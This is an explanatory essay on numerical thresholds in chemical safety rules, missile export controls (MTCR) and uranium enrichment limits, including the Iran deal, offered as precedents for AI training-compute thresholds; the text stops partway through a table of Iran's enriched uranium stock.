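# Quantitative thresholds in export control and hazardous materials law as precedents for AI

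## What a legal threshold consists of

A legal *threshold* is a number in a rule at which a legal duty or restriction begins. Governments use thresholds to control many dangerous technologies. A chemical plant in the United States must run an accident-prevention programme once it holds more than a set weight of certain substances. The 35 countries of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply their strictest export policy to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Other thresholds apply to enriched uranium, toxins, computers and encryption keys. Since 2022, governments have also begun to set them for artificial intelligence (AI).

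The AI thresholds are too new to have much of a record. The older ones have decades of history, including companies that stayed just under a limit and regulators who changed a number too late. That history is an obvious source of guidance for AI, but whether it applies depends on the details of each threshold, which include more than its number.

### Six parts

The US rules on chemical accidents have all six parts. The *quantity measured* is the weight of a listed substance. The US Environmental Protection Agency's list of regulated substances (EPA, 1994) set the *number* between 500 and 20,000 pounds for toxic substances and at 10,000 pounds for every flammable one.

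An *aggregation rule* specifies which amounts to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. The choice of rule can determine whether a facility crosses the threshold. EPA's *Aggregating a substance located in multiple processes* confirms that, under the accident rules, a plant counts each industrial process separately. A plant with 8,000 pounds of a flammable gas in each of two separate processes therefore stays under the 10,000-pound threshold, despite having 16,000 pounds on site. Under a different US regulation, on emergency planning, the same plant would count all 16,000 pounds, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 355* requires a facility to add up all it holds of a substance, regardless of location or storage method. The facility may ignore only mixtures in which the substance makes up one percent or less.

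The *duty triggered* varies from rule to rule. A company that crosses a threshold may have to file a form, write a plan, run tests or ask permission, or the activity may be prohibited altogether. Two rules with the same number can therefore have very different effects.

The next element is the *body that can change the number*, which matters most when the technology moves fast. A legislature has to pass a new law, while an agency can usually act sooner. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says the ordinary US procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and issues a final rule, can take anywhere from several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some of these steps if it has good cause. A number set by statute is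 slower to change, but it has more democratic legitimacy and opponents have fewer ways to challenge it in court.

The remaining part is a *catch-all clause*, a duty or control that applies below the threshold when there is other evidence of danger. Congress created one for chemicals in 1990. EPA's *General Duty Clause under the Clean Air Act Section 112(r)(1)* describes a duty on owners and operators at any facility where extremely hazardous substances are present, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) adds that the threshold quantities do not limit it. A plant just below the threshold falls outside the formal programme but must still operate safely. Some thresholds have no catch-all clause, so the number alone determines which cases are covered.

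### Proxies and what they cost

EPA is concerned about explosions and poisonous clouds, and it uses weight in pounds as a proxy for those dangers. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the danger a rule is meant to address.

Lawmakers can prohibit a danger in general terms or set a precise limit. Legal scholars call the first a standard and the second a rule. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) give the usual example: a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while courts or officials decide a standard's content afterwards. A driver can check a speedometer against the 55 mph limit, but can't be sure what speed is "excessive" on a wet road until a judge has decided.

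In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain why the amount of computation used to train an AI model is a good proxy. It costs little to measure, and developers can estimate it before they start, so a duty can apply in advance. Reducing it generally makes the model less capable, which discourages developers from doing so to avoid the rule. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the computers, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Most of this also holds for a weight of chemicals. An inspector can establish the weight before anything has gone wrong, and a second inspector should get the same result. But a weight threshold is less resistant to evasion, since a plant may be able to split its stock between processes without losing anything.

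A threshold based on a proxy produces two kinds of error. *Over-inclusion* catches harmless cases above the line, and *under-inclusion* misses dangerous cases below it. *The governance misspecification problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows the point from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. Some driving above 55 is safe and some driving below it is dangerous, yet "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". A rule that is easier to follow and enforce is often worth having despite these errors.

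In an invented example, a town has 100 warehouses that store solvent, and 20 of them would put the neighbours in real danger if they caught fire. The danger depends on how much solvent a warehouse holds, how near the houses are and whether the sprinklers work. The town cannot afford to inspect all 100, so it requires a fire plan from every warehouse holding more than 1,000 kilograms. Thirty warehouses hold more than that, and 15 of them are dangerous, so the rule misses five dangerous warehouses and covers 15 that are not dangerous.

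| Where the town draws the line | Warehouses above it | Harmless ones above it (over-inclusion) | Dangerous ones below it (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 50 | 31 | 1 |
| 1,000 kg | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 2,000 kg | 12 | 2 | 10 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the town would have to measure something more directly related to the danger, such as the condition of the sprinklers, and that costs more.

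The best threshold depends on the duty it triggers. If a fire plan takes an afternoon to write, 31 needless plans are a small burden and 500 kilograms looks about right. If the town means to close every warehouse above the threshold, 2,000 kilograms starts to look better. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a crude proxy for AI risk should trigger light, provisional duties, and that stricter duties generally call for a higher threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, find that the more directly a measure tracks risk, the harder it is to make. Training computation is easy to count but only loosely tied to risk. A model's tested abilities are a better guide but harder to establish. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but they are still highly unreliable.

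The town could add a second test. If the rule covers warehouses that hold more than 1,000 kilograms *or* stand within 50 metres of a house, it will miss fewer dangerous warehouses but burden more harmless ones. Replacing *or* with *and* has the opposite effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the drafters of a California AI bill made this change in 2024, moving from a definition that guarded against missing dangerous models to one that guarded against covering cheap ones.

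The town could instead leave the line at 1,000 kilograms and let the fire chief demand a plan from any warehouse that looks unsafe. This catch-all clause might catch the five dangerous warehouses below the line, if the chief finds them. But it would also bring back the vagueness the number was meant to remove, because an owner with 900 kilograms could no longer be certain of not needing a plan.

### Licences and international lists

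Many technology thresholds determine whether an exporter needs a licence. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* defines an *export licence* as a government document that permits one specific export transaction, which may be a sale of goods or a transfer of technology. The licensing agency reviews the facts of the transaction before granting or refusing permission, so a licence requirement is not in itself a ban. About 95 percent of the items that leave the United States need no licence, so the control list lets officials concentrate on the rest. Even an unlisted item may need a licence because of its destination, user or intended use.

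Numerical thresholds matter most for *dual-use* goods, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. A list can name a battle tank without giving a figure, but it cannot usefully name "computers", because those that worry a defence ministry differ mainly in degree from those in an accountant's office.

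In the United States these controls are binding law. Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the executive branch, the Department of Commerce issues the licences for most dual-use goods, and violators face criminal penalties. The US controls conform to what several international groups of supplier countries have agreed. The European Union's dual-use regulation also binds exporters directly. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, it takes its list from internationally agreed controls, and the European Commission can amend the list through a simplified procedure. Unlisted items still need authorisation if the exporter's customer intends them for uses such as chemical or nuclear weapons.

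The international groups are much looser than this suggests. The MTCR, which seven industrial countries formed in 1987, is by its own description an informal political understanding. It imposes no legally binding obligations and has no formal secretariat or means of verifying compliance. Since 2003 its guidelines have called on every member to have catch-all controls, but each member applies the guidelines through its own law and at its own discretion. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996, has 42 participating states and a small secretariat in Vienna, but each state alone decides whether to allow a transfer.

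The members of these regimes therefore agree on a number by consensus, and each government then writes it into the national law that binds exporters. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* states that a new item on the lists has no binding force until governments have taken this second step.

Consensus also means that any one member can block a change. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow MTCR member, had made agreement there even harder to reach. A government can tighten its own rules alone, but the Congressional Research Service describes the risk that foreign suppliers will make the sale instead, so that the control hurts domestic firms without keeping the technology from anyone.

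### Speeds and totals

Computing thresholds come in two kinds, which are easy to confuse because both count operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. It is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, when the numbers are in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. One kind of threshold applies to a machine's *speed*, measured in operations per second. The other applies to the *total* number of operations in a whole job, however long the job takes.

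Heim and Koessler work through a case with the A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Its top speed for one common type of arithmetic is 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Two chips running for a week, or one running for a fortnight, would double the total, and the speed of each chip would be exactly what it was before. (Chips in real use fall short of their top speed, so the true totals are lower.)

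A threshold can limit how fast a chip computes or how much total computation someone performs. An export official can check a chip's speed on its data sheet before the chip leaves the country, but checking a total requires records of how someone used the machine. Slow machines can also reach any total if their owner runs them long enough or buys more of them. Limits on speed therefore suit controls on who gets equipment, while limits on totals suit duties on how people use it.

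US export controls now restrict AI chips partly by their speed, and laws on AI models impose duties based on the total computation used in training. The thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California.

### Three questions for every case

For any threshold, it is useful to ask how the number was set, how people evaded it, and how it was updated. A firm can evade a threshold legally, and without inventing anything, by keeping its stocks slightly below the line. If enough firms do this, the result is *bunching*, an excess of regulated parties just below the threshold compared with the number that would be there without it. Updating matters even where nobody evades the threshold, because a proxy that fits the danger well in one decade can fit it badly in the next.

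*The governance misspecification problem* includes a short case that answers all three, although the number in it is only implied. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. An object is not in orbit until it has gone round once, so the threshold was one full circuit. That threshold seems to have come from the word "orbit" more than from any judgement about which weapons were dangerous. The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent missiles into an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. This was legal, and it let the missiles avoid the American early-warning system. The United States eventually improved its warning system enough to cancel the advantage. In 1979 the Soviets accepted a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

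## Missile range and payload limits

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) wanted to slow the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. As a proxy, they used the ability to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. The test applies to each missile individually, regardless of the size of the shipment.

### Where 500 and 300 came from

In November 1982 the Reagan administration adopted a policy of hindering the spread of foreign military missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya had all held conspicuous missile tests between 1978 and 1980, and Iraq had tried to buy rocket stages from Italy. Officials then had to decide which missiles the policy covered. Speier (1995), who worked on the negotiations as a Defense Department official, recounts them in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a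 policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprints his passage on the range and payload limits.

A Defense Department working group met on 3 June 1983 and tentatively agreed on three figures. For payload, a staff member in the nonproliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The working group chose a number near the bottom of that range. For distance, it looked at Korea, the most compact theatre of war to which it expected such missiles to spread. Planners there would want to keep their launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres. The third figure, for accuracy, is not part of the final test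 for complete missiles.

Both numbers had a basis, though a limited one. One rested on a single specialist's estimate and the other on an inspection of a single theatre. Both also reflected conditions at the time they were set. A country that later built lighter warheads could threaten its neighbours with a missile whose payload capacity fell below the threshold.

According to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, the founders instead modelled the limits on the Soviet Scud-B, which had a range of 300 kilometres and was the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. Speier was closer to the decision, so his account is probably the better guide to how the group reasoned. But a threshold that did not cover the Scud would have been of little use, since in 1987 it was the only widespread ballistic missile above the actual threshold.

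The United States opened talks in 1983 with Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, and Canada and Japan joined later. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* dates an interim agreement to 1985 and the public announcement to 16 April 1987. According to Speier, in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, the governments spent a year and a half of that time on how to treat space rockets. It was hard to avoid restricting some peaceful rockets, because the hardware that puts a satellite into orbit is interchangeable with that of a ballistic missile. Exempting them would have made the regime easier to support, but also much easier to evade. All seven governments eventually agreed to restrict space rockets and ballistic missiles identically.

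The MTCR's negotiators also considered giving it the features of a treaty but decided against it. Speier gives two reasons, both of which are relevant to thresholds generally. Parties to a treaty tend to assume that it permits whatever it does not prohibit. And if a later treaty set a limit of 500 kilometres, a seller of 400-kilometre missiles could cite that limit and ignore the MTCR's lower one.

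### Category I and Category II

Missiles and drones above both thresholds belong to *Category I*, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Members agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. Governments rarely approve such an export, and one that does takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. Members also agreed to ban all exports of factories that make Category I items, because selling one creates a new supplier.

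*Category II* covers a much longer list of fuels, materials, components and test equipment, most of which have other uses. Governments decide case by case whether to allow their export. Under MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the regime's control list, a system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the item.

The regime does not cover manned aircraft, although they can also deliver nuclear weapons. Wolfsthal thought this exemption explained some of China's resistance to the rules. Chinese officials seemed to worry more about advanced fighter-bombers than about missiles. In 1992, the United States agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan while pressing China to stop selling missiles.

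### The M-11 and the trade-off rule

A missile's maximum range falls as its payload rises, so the test is whether it can fly at least 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. A seller, however, can advertise the range for any payload. If the advertised payload is well above 500 kilograms, the advertised range may be under 300 kilometres even though the missile passes the test.

China's M-11 had a reported range of 280 kilometres with a payload of 800 kilograms. China consistently argued that the regime did not cover the missile because its range was below 300 kilometres. The United States replied, in Wolfsthal's summary, that the M-11 would fly further than 300 kilometres if its payload were cut to 500 kilograms. The advertised figures show only that the range with the lighter payload is more than 280 kilometres, and whether it exceeds 300 is a matter of engineering judgement. The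 Annex requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload but gives no formula for doing so.

The United States imposed sanctions in June 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan. China promised verbally that November to observe the MTCR's guidelines, and put the promise in writing in February 1992. US Secretary of State James Baker told reporters that, according to Chinese officials, the promise covered the M-11. In August 1993 the United States determined that China had sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions again, but it did not establish that China had sent complete missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington* reports that some US analysts were unsure whether the missiles shipped were M-11s or a version that China had modified to stay within the rules.

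In October 1994 the United States and China agreed on the principle of *inherent capability*. Under the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a missile would count if it could generate enough energy to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, regardless of the range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised. Secretary of State Warren Christopher's description, reported in Scherr's *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (1994), was somewhat broader and included any missile that someone could modify to meet the threshold. In return for China's acceptance of the rule, the United States waived the 1993 sanctions. Wolfsthal points out, however, that no Chinese official ever said in public that the M-11 fell under it.

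An aircraft with a light payload and a long range can also trade range for payload. *South Korea's Long Bow*, from the Nautilus Institute, describes a planned South Korean drone that would carry 2,000 kilograms of fuel. With a 500-kilogram warhead in place of some of that fuel, the drone could still have flown more than 300 kilometres.

For its first 15 years the regime did not define "range" or "payload". Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* reports that some members took advantage of this. Cruise missiles burn more fuel at some altitudes, so a government could calculate a missile's range at an inefficient altitude to get a figure under 300 kilometres. The members agreed on definitions in Warsaw in September 2002. Range is now the greatest one-way distance a vehicle can fly with full tanks and no wind, assuming the most fuel-efficient flight for drones and cruise missiles.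 External limits, such as the reach of a radio link, do not reduce it. Payload is everything the vehicle can carry that does not keep it flying, and the definition lists what to include for each type of vehicle.

### Missiles built to fit

A precise definition stops sellers from misdescribing a missile, but a designer can still build one that falls below the limit. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, the Iskander-E, with a stated range of 280 kilometres. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia and India developed together, had a stated range of 290 kilometres. Russia was an MTCR member during most of that work, but India did not join until June 2016, according to Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Nine months later, in March 2017, India tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 kilometres. An increase of more than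 half so soon after India joined suggests that the law had limited the missile's range more than engineering had.

The two missiles show that governments and manufacturers treat the limit as a design target, as chip makers later did with US limits on AI chips. Two examples are too few to demonstrate that designs bunch near the limit, which would require counting all the designs near it and estimating where they would have been without it.

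South Korea's case is better documented because its limits were explicit. Under a 1979 understanding with the United States, it limited its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. The limit rose to 300 kilometres in 2001, when South Korea joined the regime, and to 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload in 2012. The two governments dropped the limits in 2021. While the 300-kilometre limit was in force, South Korea also had a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres but only a limited payload, which shows that a country could gain range by reducing payload.

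### Smaller warheads and stated intentions

That gap became more worrying after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh far less than 500 kilograms. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) describes how the members responded in 1992 and 1993 by extending the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction and making two changes to the controls.

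A new entry on the control list, *Item 19*, covers missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres with any payload. These fall into Category II, which has lighter export restrictions. A new clause on intended use extends the presumption of denial to any missile, and any item on the list, if the exporting government judges "on the basis of all available, persuasive information" that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The list now also includes some drones, regardless of range or payload, if they can carry spraying equipment with a capacity above 20 litres.

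| What the buyer wants | Range test | Payload test | What the exporting government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I missile or drone | 300 km or more | 500 kg or more | Presume denial, whatever the purpose |
| Other long-range missile or drone (Item 19) | 300 km or more | None | Decide case by case |
| Drone with large spraying equipment (Item 19) | None | None | Decide case by case |
| Any missile meant for weapons of mass destruction | None | None | Presume denial |

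The intended-use clause is a catch-all for missiles below the threshold, and the 2003 catch-all controls extend this approach to unlisted goods. An export catch-all applies only when somebody has evidence about the buyer, whereas the general duty of care in US chemical law binds the owner of a dangerous substance at all times. A government with good intelligence can therefore stop a missile sale that another government would approve in good faith. The Arms Control Association calls assessing intended use more difficult and more subjective than checking a capability.

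It is also harder to get countries outside the regime to accept the 1993 clause on intentions than the numerical limits. In November 2000 China publicly promised not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. The pledge's definition of such missiles, quoted in Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, repeats the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures. Yet the Congressional Research Service (2002) was unsure whether China had ever accepted the clause on intentions. One advantage of a numerical threshold is that a government can adopt it without trusting the judgement of those who set it.

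### Drones and revision by reinterpretation

The founders included drones from the start, because a drone and a cruise missile are largely interchangeable. Few countries wanted to buy large drones in 1987, but many did by the 2010s. The American Predator and Reaper were in Category I, so the presumption was that the United States would refuse to sell them.

Changing the control list takes consensus. *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that two years of US talks with the other members failed to produce an agreement. On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would unilaterally treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour. The White House argued that the standards were more than three decades old, gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage and left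 allies with inferior equipment.

In effect this added airspeed as a third condition for US exports, keeping strict treatment for fast cruise missiles but lifting it for slower aircraft. The agreed text did not change; the United States relied on the discretion that the guidelines leave to each member. The Commerce Department wrote the new reading into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it. CSIS complains that the State Department's procedures for applying the policy added delays and conditions, so the practical effect was smaller than the announcement implied.

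In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners, while keeping the presumption of denial. On 15 September the second Trump administration went further for drones. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* quotes the State Department as saying that it would now review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for a sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. Since the regime has always exempted manned aircraft, treating drones similarly removed the range and payload thresholds from the decision.

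Formal amendment by consensus changed much less over the same period. The Annex of March 2024 still lists reconnaissance drones at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, and according to NTI the only amendment that year concerned a technical note on iron alloys. Reinterpreting the limits is faster, but any other member can do it too, and the same number then means different things in different countries.

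China, still outside the MTCR, uses flight endurance as a measure. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes rules that took effect on 18 November 2026, which tighten controls on some riskier drone items and ease procedures for products now common in civilian use. One threshold is three hours of flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 kilometres in that time, so for slow aircraft the Chinese threshold is close to the MTCR's. A drone twice as fast could cover the same distance in 90 minutes and fall below the Chinese threshold if judged by endurance alone.

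### Whether the line still works

CSIS argues that the regime is out of date. In the 1980s a ballistic missile programme was the best single sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons, because an inaccurate missile was of little use without a very large warhead. With precision guidance, armies now want long-range missiles and drones for ordinary war, so many buyers have no nuclear ambitions. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now sell to Russia. CSIS also argues that US refusals to export encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries and gave China an opening in the market. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022.

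The rules also covered missile interceptors, which nobody regards as a nuclear threat. A buyer could in principle convert an interceptor's powerful booster into an attack missile. This interpretation of the rules delayed foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3 defence system for years, though Germany is now buying it.

Spector (2018) defends the regime by pointing to its results. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned their joint Condor II missile in 1990. Brazil ended two missile programmes, and South Africa ended one along with a closely related space rocket. Several Eastern European states destroyed missiles above the threshold, and Libya agreed in 2003 to do the same. Most countries today have neither such missiles nor weapons of mass destruction. The threshold helped by giving diplomats something specific to ask for, and the United States often required countries to give up Category I missiles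 in return for supporting their membership.

It is hard to say how much of this the regime caused, as Spector acknowledges. Other possible causes include the collapse of the Soviet Union, changes of government, and the UN Security Council's order to remove Iraq's missiles. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all expanded their arsenals despite the regime. Spector's list also includes a Chinese decision in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan, but this example looks weak because the United States found in 1993 that M-11 equipment had gone there. It is also hard to show that export refusals created the Turkish drone industry, because Turkey might have built one anyway.

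The two sides disagree less about the past than they first appear to. CSIS accepts that the presumption of denial did "tremendous good" for many years, and would keep the Annex as a guide to what should not go to hostile countries. It objects to the duty the threshold triggers. For close allies it wants a presumption of approval, including for help with building factories, which the regime currently bans outright. The 500 kg and 300 km figures could stay, but the buyer's identity would then matter more than the missile's performance.

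## The 20 percent enrichment boundary and negotiated enrichment caps

The missile rules use range and payload together. The main threshold for uranium also began with two quantities, an enrichment percentage and a weight, but only the percentage remains.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium weapons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel below 5 percent, and weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines *highly enriched uranium* (HEU) as uranium containing 20 percent or more uranium-235. Enriched uranium below that level is *low-enriched uranium* (LEU).

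### A compromise from 1954

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20 percent line to a single memorandum. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, under a programme called Atoms for Peace. American officials then planned to export research reactors and their fuel. A National Security Council directive of August 1954 said the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", but no agency had officially defined the term. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition.

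Hafstad's principle was that no foreign country should receive enough material for even one small nuclear weapon. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that uranium enriched to 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon", and Hafstad considered it safe in any quantity. If safety had been the only concern, the limit would probably have been 10 percent.

Reactor performance, however, favored higher enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) explains that higher enrichment allows a more compact core and gives researchers a stronger supply of neutrons. American research reactors used fuel enriched to 93 percent, which nobody intended to export. A foreign reactor using 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than its American counterpart. Hafstad thought this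 would not greatly raise the reactor's cost or reduce its usefulness.

He therefore accepted 20 percent, but uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would count as harmless only if the total held by any one country stayed under a cap. The cap fell as enrichment rose, to about 31 kilograms at 20 percent. Even with the full amount, he wrote, making a weapon would "require the utmost ingenuity". The total included everything in the country, not just the contents of one reactor or one shipment.

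### How the weight cap disappeared

The cap was based on an incorrect forecast of demand. Hafstad assumed that most customers would want very low-power reactors and that most of the fuel could be at 10 percent or less. He suggested an initial allocation of 100 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for between three and fifty reactors. But many customers soon preferred 20 percent fuel, partly because American companies sold several larger reactors abroad. A typical one held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium in its core, so a country with just one could exceed the cap after refuelling it and storing the spent fuel on site. Germany and Japan, which were building more than one facility, would have exceeded it quickly.

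In 1958 the United States abandoned the percentage limit too and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country too little of this fuel to run any sizeable reactor. Exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone and almost 18 tonnes in total by 1978. IPFM attributes the exports to the Cold War, in which both superpowers used research reactors to win allies. Together they supplied reactors with weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons.

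India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation an urgent issue again, and the United States revived the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports. In 1978 it set up a programme to develop fuels enriched to below 20 percent for reactors that used HEU. In 1980 an IAEA-led international study of the nuclear fuel cycle recommended enrichment of 20 percent or less for research reactors. It described that level as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use.

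That statement is much stronger than Hafstad's. The IAEA classes LEU as "indirect use" material, meaning that nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it without further enrichment or transmutation. As Brown and Glaser point out, this is not entirely consistent with the 1954 analysis, which treated 20 percent uranium as a possible, if difficult, weapon material and therefore limited its quantity. The officials who revived the percentage did not consider reviving the weight cap.

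The 20 percent limit has still been useful because it gave the conversion programme a clear target. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had exported so that they could run on fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Governments plan to end civilian use of HEU by 2035, and they count a country as cleared once it holds less than one kilogram of it. The 19.75 percent fuel standard is as clear a case of designing to a limit as the 280-kilometre missile, but here the governments that set the limit wanted designers to do so.

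### Why a percentage misleads about time

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the effort needed to reach weapon-grade, even though it is only about a fifth of the way there in concentration.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Suppose a plant could remove the other atoms without losing any of the 7. It would have to remove about 825 atoms to reach 4 percent, leaving 175. Removing another 140 would bring the uranium to 20 percent, about 23 more would bring it to 60 percent, and about 4 more would bring it to 90 percent.

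Real plants cannot pick out individual atoms. They repeatedly split uranium into a richer portion and a poorer one. Engineers measure the effort in units of *separative work*, which reflect how much material the plant processes and how much the two portions differ in enrichment. The pattern is similar to the one in the atom count. By commonly published estimates, a plant has done between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total work when uranium reaches 4 percent, about nine-tenths at 20 percent and about 99 percent at 60 percent. The exact shares depend on assumptions such as how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

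Enriching uranium from 4 to 20 percent takes more work than enriching it from 20 to 90 percent, even though the percentage rises by only 16 points rather than 70. A government that watches only the percentage will therefore tend to be alarmed too late.

Enrichment time also depends on the number of centrifuges, the spinning machines that most modern plants use. Each centrifuge performs a certain amount of separative work per year, so twice as many finish the same job in half the time. The number of centrifuges sets the speed of enrichment, while a stock of enriched uranium represents the total work already done. The same distinction between speed and total applies to computing. A limit on enrichment level controls neither the number of centrifuges nor the size of the stock.

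### The 2015 limits on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had to cover all of these quantities. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is suitable for power-reactor fuel, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Both limits were to last 15 years. For the first 10 years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model.

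The other governments worried about *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon if it decided to do so. American officials estimated it at two or three months before the deal and wanted it to be at least a year, long enough for inspectors to notice and for governments to respond. Inspectors cannot measure breakout time, because it is an estimate about a hypothetical decision, but they can check the enrichment level, the stock and the number of centrifuges, which together largely determine it.

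Any one of the three limits would have been easy to get around without the others. A cap on the enrichment level alone would have let Iran accumulate many tonnes at 3.67 percent, with most of the separative work for weapons-grade uranium already done. A cap on the stock alone would have let it hold its 300 kilograms at a much higher level. A cap on centrifuges alone would have slowed Iran down, but it could still have built up a large stock over many years.

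The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Uranium makes up only about two-thirds of the compound's weight, so the limit was about 203 kilograms of uranium. Because the IAEA reports Iran's stock as the weight of uranium alone, comparing its figures directly with 300 kilograms understates the excess.

Unlike the 20 percent line, these limits had end dates. Critics of the deal, including President Trump, objected that Iran could wait for the limits to expire. But an agreement required end dates, because Iran insisted that it should eventually be treated like any other member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The limits failed long before they were due to expire.

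### Past the cap

The United States withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step exactly a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021. Its stock of enriched uranium passed the limit at the start of July 2019, and about a week later it was enriching uranium to as much as 4.5 percent. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April.

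The step to 4.5 percent made little technical difference, since power reactors use fuel at similar levels. It was probably meant to press the European governments to deliver the economic benefits of the deal. A precise cap makes such signalling possible, because a government can exceed it by a chosen amount and rely on inspectors to report it. The later steps were more than signals. Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs almost no further separative work to reach weapons grade, and power reactors don't use it.

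The last detailed estimate of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The total was 9,874.9 kilograms, more than 48 times the limit. Of this, 9,040.5 kilograms was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA divides into bands by enrichment level. The shares in the last column of the table below are approximate because they assume that all the uranium in each band was enriched to the top of that band.

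| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Share of the weight | Approximate share of the uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | 26% | 7% |
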